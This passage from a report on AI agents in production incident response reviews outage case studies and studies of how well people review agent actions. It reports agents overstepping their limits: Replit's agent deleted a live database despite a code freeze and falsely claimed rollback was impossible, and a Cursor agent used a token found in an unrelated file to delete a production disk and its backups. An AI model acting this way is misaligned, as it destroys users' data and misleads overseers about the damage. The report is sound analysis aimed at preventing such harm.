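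AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched off the automatic failover at 9:36, which returned the healthy servers to service and ended the extra connection errors. A faster diagnosis could have saved much of that time. The deciding evidence was whether the rejected servers could still answer customers' requests, and an agent should make the same kind of second check before it believes an alert. AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in a failover, which would contain a similar mistake even if nobody had diagnosed it.

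An automated repair also did damage in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. When the credentials on its servers expired, automation tried to replace the servers, but EC2 couldn't supply new ones. The unfinished replacements left some customers' databases unable to answer queries, and AWS didn't finish restoring them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main event ended. The automation should have confirmed that a new server was available before taking the old one out of use.

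The outage also kept customers from opening or updating cases with AWS's support engineers for almost three hours. A team whose agent escalates incidents to those engineers therefore needs another way to reach a person.

### Two disputed cases at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Four people told the *Financial Times* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It called the event extremely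 limited and said no customer had inquired about it.

Both accounts may be true. Misconfigured access would explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not what led it to do so. As TechTarget points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its statement. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. The newspaper reported that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so it evidently thinks a second person could prevent a repeat.

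Amazon's postmortem is internal, so outsiders don't know what first went wrong, what the agent diagnosed or how service was restored. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention" in at least two outages. That could describe incident response or a programming task that ran into trouble. The second outage reportedly involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company.

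The other disputed case concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had several outages within a week in early 2026. In one of them, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that only this outage involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also says the error did so much damage because Amazon's systems let it spread too far. Fortune (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document Amazon had prepared for a meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that this reference was gone before the meeting.

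Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer was handling an incident at the time. The case is still relevant because, according to Amazon, the tool only gave advice, yet having a person between the agent and the live system didn't stop the mistake. If the tool had shown the wiki page's date, the engineer might have checked the advice against the current system first.

### Deletions during coding work

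On 18 July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a business community for software founders. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, and after repeated instructions to leave it alone. The agent was doing coding work rather than incident response, since nobody had asked it to restore a failing service.

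Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, when asked for a reason, said it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to fix.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Someone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand, or overwritten the copy that could still be restored. An agent's claim that damage can't be undone therefore needs checking as much as its diagnosis does.

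Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced safeguards including a planning-only mode, better rollback and automatic separation of development and production databases, according to Fortune (2025). The separation is probably the most valuable, because an agent without access to the production database can't delete it, even if the agent ignores a written code freeze.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

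To delete the volume, the agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also gave permission to delete production data. The volume turned out to hold the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent backup PocketOS could recover elsewhere was three months old.

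Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms the command and says that Railway's software carried it out as it would have done for the same request from a person's command line. In its own account, again written afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

The agent had no evidence for that guess, and too much was at stake to act on it. Suppose a correct deletion would have saved ten minutes on the staging task, while a mistaken one caused 30 hours of disruption, which is roughly how long PocketOS had been in trouble when Crane wrote. The threshold L / (B + L) is then 1,800/1,810, so the agent should have been at least 99.4% sure. It could have checked which environments used the volume with a quick, read-only query. It could also have stopped and asked, since a failed credential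 in staging wasn't hurting any customer.

Crane emphasises that the agent broke its written rules. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that records versions of code, so read literally, it doesn't cover hosted disks. The rule didn't prevent the deletion, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, let customers restrict what each token can do, and store backups apart from the data. Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, but his account agrees with Railway's on the main technical facts.

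Crane's customers spent that Saturday serving people whose bookings had vanished, while he helped to reconstruct the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The delay gives people time to notice and reverse a command, but it had previously applied only to deletions through Railway's website. A Railway employee explained this gap in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about another customer who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did.

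A shorter report from another Railway customer, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* by johanstivenrengifo, is closer to incident response. The customer asked the agent to analyse a connection error. The agent reportedly deleted the database, set up a new one and replaced the disk that held the data with an empty one. Read-only access would have been enough for the diagnosis requested. This is one user's unverified account, and the thread was closed without a public explanation, so it supports little beyond the need for that restriction.

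### The cases compared

The table compares the seven main cases. The last column gives the control that, in hindsight, would most likely have prevented or reduced the damage.

| Case | Kind of work | Harmful change | Damage | What ended it | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Incident response by people | Removed new code from seven working servers | Part of a loss of over $460 million | Knight stopped the orders; method not given | A timed rule to disconnect, then a comparison of the servers |
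| GitHub, 2018 | Automatic failover | Moved databases to the other coast | About a day of degraded service | Restoring backups and resynchronising the copies | A ban on failover between regions, or a short wait |
| AWS, October 2025 | Automatic failover during a larger outage | Removed healthy servers | Connection errors for some customers | Engineers switched off the failover | Earlier diagnosis and a limit on capacity removed |
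| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Unclear | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Reportedly 13 hours without Cost Explorer in one region | Not published | Narrower permissions and a second reviewer |
| Amazon's shopping site, 2026 | Unclear | Engineer followed outdated advice | One of several outages in a week | Not published | Checking the advice against the current system |
| Replit, July 2025 | Coding | Deleted the production database | Data missing until recovery | Rollback | No access from development to production |
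| PocketOS, April 2026 | Coding | Deleted a disk and its backups | Three months of records missing for at least 30 hours | Railway recovered the data | Narrow tokens, separate backups and delayed deletion |

An escalation timer would have helped most at Knight Capital, where losses grew minute by minute and people had time to intervene. It might also have shortened the load-balancer failure at AWS if it had brought in someone able to switch off the failover. It would not have prevented the split between GitHub's databases or the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, because each happened before a timer could expire. Limits on actions as fast and destructive as deletions have to be in place before the agent starts work.

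Human review has a similar weakness. GitHub's failover finished before anyone could have read a request to approve it. A reviewer could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, but only if the request had stated that the volume held production data. If it had included only the agent's description of a staging volume with a credential problem, a busy engineer might well have approved the deletion.

### How many early fixes go right

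Nobody can estimate from these cases how often an early fix does serious harm. That would require a count of all early fixes, and companies rarely write about the ones that worked. In the AWS outage, several mitigations worked but attracted little attention, including temporary measures that repaired important internal tools by 1:15 a.m., more than an hour before DynamoDB fully recovered.

The missing count could change whether early action looks worthwhile. Suppose responders at many companies make 10,000 early fixes in a year, of which 9,000 save ten minutes each and ten add 13 hours each. The fixes save 90,000 minutes and lose 7,800, so acting early is clearly worthwhile, even though the ten failures might be the only fixes that anyone outside the companies hears about. If 100 fixes went that badly wrong, the losses would rise to 78,000 minutes and cancel most of the gain. A handful of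 published disasters could come from either ten such failures or 100.

The cases also do not establish whether agents are more dangerous than people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates. The press may report agents' mistakes more readily than people's. The failure of a cost-tracking tool in one region would hardly have made international news if an engineer had typed the command. On the other hand, companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to keep their own failures private. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without internal incident records from several companies.

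## What studies show about the people who review the agent

When an agent has to ask before it acts, the safeguard depends on an engineer recognising a wrong diagnosis. No published experiment appears to have shown on-call engineers a mix of right and wrong AI diagnoses and counted how many wrong ones they approved. The nearest evidence comes from studies of doctors, programmers and users of coding agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar gap across the field: most work on oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI at work.

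### Automation bias

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and also deprives them of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails (as summarised in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). An engineer whose agent handles the routine alerts gets only the incidents it couldn't solve, and she has less practice than if she had handled everything herself.

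Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose an agent wrongly blames the online shop's checkout service for the payment incident. An engineer who approves a restart of checkout makes an error of commission. If she also fails to look at the payment service because the agent didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission.

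*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong advice from an AI system led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. The study reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments. Because that total includes assessments in which the AI was right, the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice.

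People also check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions marked as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. In incident response, approving a restart takes one click, but showing that the restart is wrong may mean searching several dashboards.

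*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An on-call engineer who distrusts the agent might reject a correct rollback and prolong the outage.

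### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The experiment that most closely resembles an engineer judging a diagnosis is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, for example that a list is sorted. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

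If engineers judged diagnoses equally well and an agent were right in 60 of 100 incidents, they would approve about 44 of the 60 correct diagnoses and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. About 69% of the approved diagnoses would then be correct, up from 60%, but the engineers would have rejected 16 correct ones.

Plain-language explanations, which most incident agents provide, did not help the programmers overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident than with no explanation (4.25 versus 3.99). The functions were small textbook exercises and the assertions came from older models, so the percentages may not apply to incidents. But the programmers could read an entire function on one screen, which an engineer can't do with a failing service.

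Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it had a defect that set off no warning, and in others it had a defect that made an automatic check fail. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could expose the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. A restart that clears an alert without removing the fault resembles a silent defect, because every visible sign suggests success.

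A wrong answer can also lead a person into a long, useless search. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports on a debugging experiment that recorded several "hallucination loops", in which programmers kept following a model's bad advice with no prospect of success. During an outage, an escalation timer that stops only when service recovers would limit the time lost this way.

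### How often people approve an agent's requests

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command or change a file, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93% and attributes it to "approval fatigue". A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

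Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

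Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence for a claim that practitioners often make without data. Budichenko, for example, writes in his conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response* that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions" but cites no measurements. The experiment supports him in the case of coding, with two reservations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a failing service. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic replacement for human approval, and this replacement blocked 89% of the same commands.

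The decline over a session matters for incident response because agents run many read-only commands before they change anything, as in the live tests by Clark and colleagues. An engineer who had to approve each command might be clicking "yes" out of habit by the time the agent proposed something risky.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that they don't approve everything by reflex, but the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because some rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste.

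In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't measure whether users stop harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

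*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also favours supervising an agent while it works, arguing that people can't reliably catch its errors by reviewing only its output. On-call engineers often can't do this. Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, recommends starting an agent when the page goes out, so that its analysis is ready when the engineer reaches her computer five or ten minutes later. The agent may therefore finish before she can supervise it.

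### What the Nissist study measured

Nissist, the Microsoft system that follows troubleshooting guides, is one of the few incident tools researchers have tested with on-call engineers. In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 20 engineers, from new hires to experienced staff, the same five incidents. Each engineer handled some incidents with Nissist and the rest by hand, and the researchers balanced the assignments so that half the engineers used Nissist on each incident. They kept each engineer's total time between 30 minutes and an hour.

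| Measure | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated without human intervention | 77.19% | 52.63% |
| Steps that needed a person | 11.28% | 15.79% |
| Average number of turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |
| Reduction in time to mitigate | 98.93% | 94.85% |

An and colleagues report the time savings as percentages and don't give the actual times. A 98.93% reduction would, for example, turn a 20-minute job into one of 13 seconds, which would leave the engineer almost no time to check what the system was doing.

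The Nissist study did not plant any wrong suggestions or count how many of Nissist's errors the engineers caught. "Human intervention" in the study means that the system needed a person to complete a step, not that a person noticed a mistake. The study also did not measure whether the faults came back. It supports the claim that engineers can work faster with Nissist on incidents that resemble its guides, but it provides no evidence about the engineers' value as a safeguard.

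### Why review is harder during an incident

An outage adds time pressure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews about everyday AI use, one student said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". In the pathology experiment, experts gave up a correct answer about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Time pressure might therefore make an engineer's mistakes more harmful without making them more frequent.

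The reviewer may also be short of sleep. Palcuie describes an engineer in a four-person rotation who is paged at 3 a.m., paged again at 4:30 about a different database, and expected to look presentable at a 9 a.m. meeting. The experiments described here didn't test people who had just been woken, so their results may overstate how well reviewers perform at night.

A fluent explanation can mislead even a reviewer who checks its facts. In *Causely* (2026), a benchmark published by a vendor, testers asked Codex for the root cause of an incident that didn't exist. Codex found refused connections in a checkout service's logs and traced them to the restart of a product-catalogue pod 74 minutes earlier. A reviewer who looked up the log lines would have found them. To catch the error, she would have had to check whether any requests were currently failing, which the agent hadn't done. The vendor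 sells a remedy for this problem and so had a reason to feature the example, but the scenario is realistic.

The agent also decides how much of its proposed action the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level detail. An engineer might be right to approve "roll back the payment service" even though the command names the wrong version. Showing her every command would reveal the error, but it would also produce the long series of requests that wore down Anthropic's testers.

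### Losing practice and losing sleep

Palcuie asks what an engineer learns if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, she approves it, and it works. He thinks senior responders are better at the job because they have seen more failures, including some they handled badly, not because they are cleverer. Junior engineers used to gain this experience from easy incidents. If an agent handles those, he fears, junior engineers will be unprepared for incidents the model can't fix. He also worries that engineers who are never woken by a fault have less reason to remove its cause.

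Engineers could lose much of their practice. If five engineers share 100 incidents a year, each handles 20. If an agent takes the easiest 80, each engineer handles four hard ones, or one every three months.

Evidence that using an agent erodes on-call engineers' skills is still thin. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that pathologists may lose the trained eye they need to judge an AI once it examines the routine bone-marrow samples. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said her coding skills were "getting rusty". *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. None of these sources measured on-call engineers' skills before and after they started using an agent, which a proper test would require.

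The usual reply is that this practice is hard on engineers. Palcuie calls on-call work a "tax" on people's sleep, attention and relationships, needed because systems can't run unattended. He hopes that agents will take over the standard fixes so that engineers can spend their time preventing whole classes of incident. Engineers wanted relief before language-model agents arrived. *AutoTSG* (2022) reports interviews with ten Microsoft on-call engineers, who had handled an average of 1,852 incidents each. All ten said that automating their troubleshooting guides would help, and the benefits they named included a lighter on-call load and fewer human errors. Only a third of the 30 engineers invited agreed to an interview, so the sample may overrepresent those enthusiastic about automation.

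An agent may also help newcomers learn. Palcuie describes a teammate who was two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work. Using Claude, the teammate found the line of code behind a series of crashes before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. It's unclear whether the teammate could later have found such a fault alone. But tired engineers don't learn much at 3 a.m. anyway, and a team can arrange practice during the day.

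### Which remedies researchers have tested

**Showing contrary evidence.** A report that lists the evidence against its own diagnosis should make errors easier to notice. *JustDiag!* (2026) describes a diagnosis tool that presents evidence, alternatives and uncertainty along with its answer, but warns that excessive trust could still let wrong diagnoses through. One of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a similar display, which stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem, and can increase it otherwise. An agent should therefore give the engineer one quick test that could prove its diagnosis wrong.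 For the shop's payment incident, that might be a graph of memory use on the old and new versions.

A better-supported method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. An engineer could look at the telemetry and write down her own leading explanation before opening the agent's. This takes time, so it suits partial failures better than total outages. Anthropic found a comparable effect in the program that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, which performed better when it couldn't read the agent's messages or the results of its tools. The company says this prevents the agent from talking the program into a bad decision. Even so, the program missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Because it judges whether an action is dangerous and authorised, it could also approve a permitted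 restart based on a wrong diagnosis.

**Scaling review to reversibility.** The earlier formula shows why the same approval step can help with one action and hurt with another. The table assumes an agent that is right 60% of the time, a correct fix that saves 30 minutes, and reviewers as accurate as Kaufman and Murali's programmers. It also assumes that a rejected fix saves no time and that review is instant.

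| Time a wrong action adds | Average gain without review | Average gain with review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (easy to reverse) | 17.2 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| 40 minutes (restart empties a cache) | 2.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 10 hours (data restored from backup) | −222 minutes | −109 minutes |

Review does harm for the reversible action because it blocks too many correct fixes. It helps for the restart if it takes less than about three minutes. It halves the expected loss for the destructive action, but even with review, software should block that action until someone has independently verified the cause. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that asking a person after an irreversible action only notifies them and gives them no control over it.

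No experiment appears to have tested this policy in incident response. Anthropic has adopted a version of it for coding. Software now approves most routine actions, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

A team can run practice drills by breaking a test system during working hours and having engineers repair it without the agent. This preserves the experience that Bainbridge and Palcuie worry engineers will lose. The team can also plant wrong diagnoses in the drill and count how many the engineers approve, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. None of the studies above tests whether such drills make people better reviewers, but planting wrong diagnoses would give a team its own detection rate to use in the calculation above, instead of a figure for programmers.

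**Sampling closed cases.** *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a security product that closes any reported email its agent considers harmless, so that analysts don't spend time on it. Analysts working through the queue therefore don't see the emails that the agent closed by mistake. The same problem arises when an incident agent dismisses alerts as noise, and the way to find these errors is to have people reopen a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

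If 2% of closed cases are wrong, a team must reopen about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, assuming its reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the team must reopen about 300. Nobody appears to have tested how well reopening closed cases works for incident agents. A team with 100 incidents a year can reopen them all, starting with those whose alerts have since returned.
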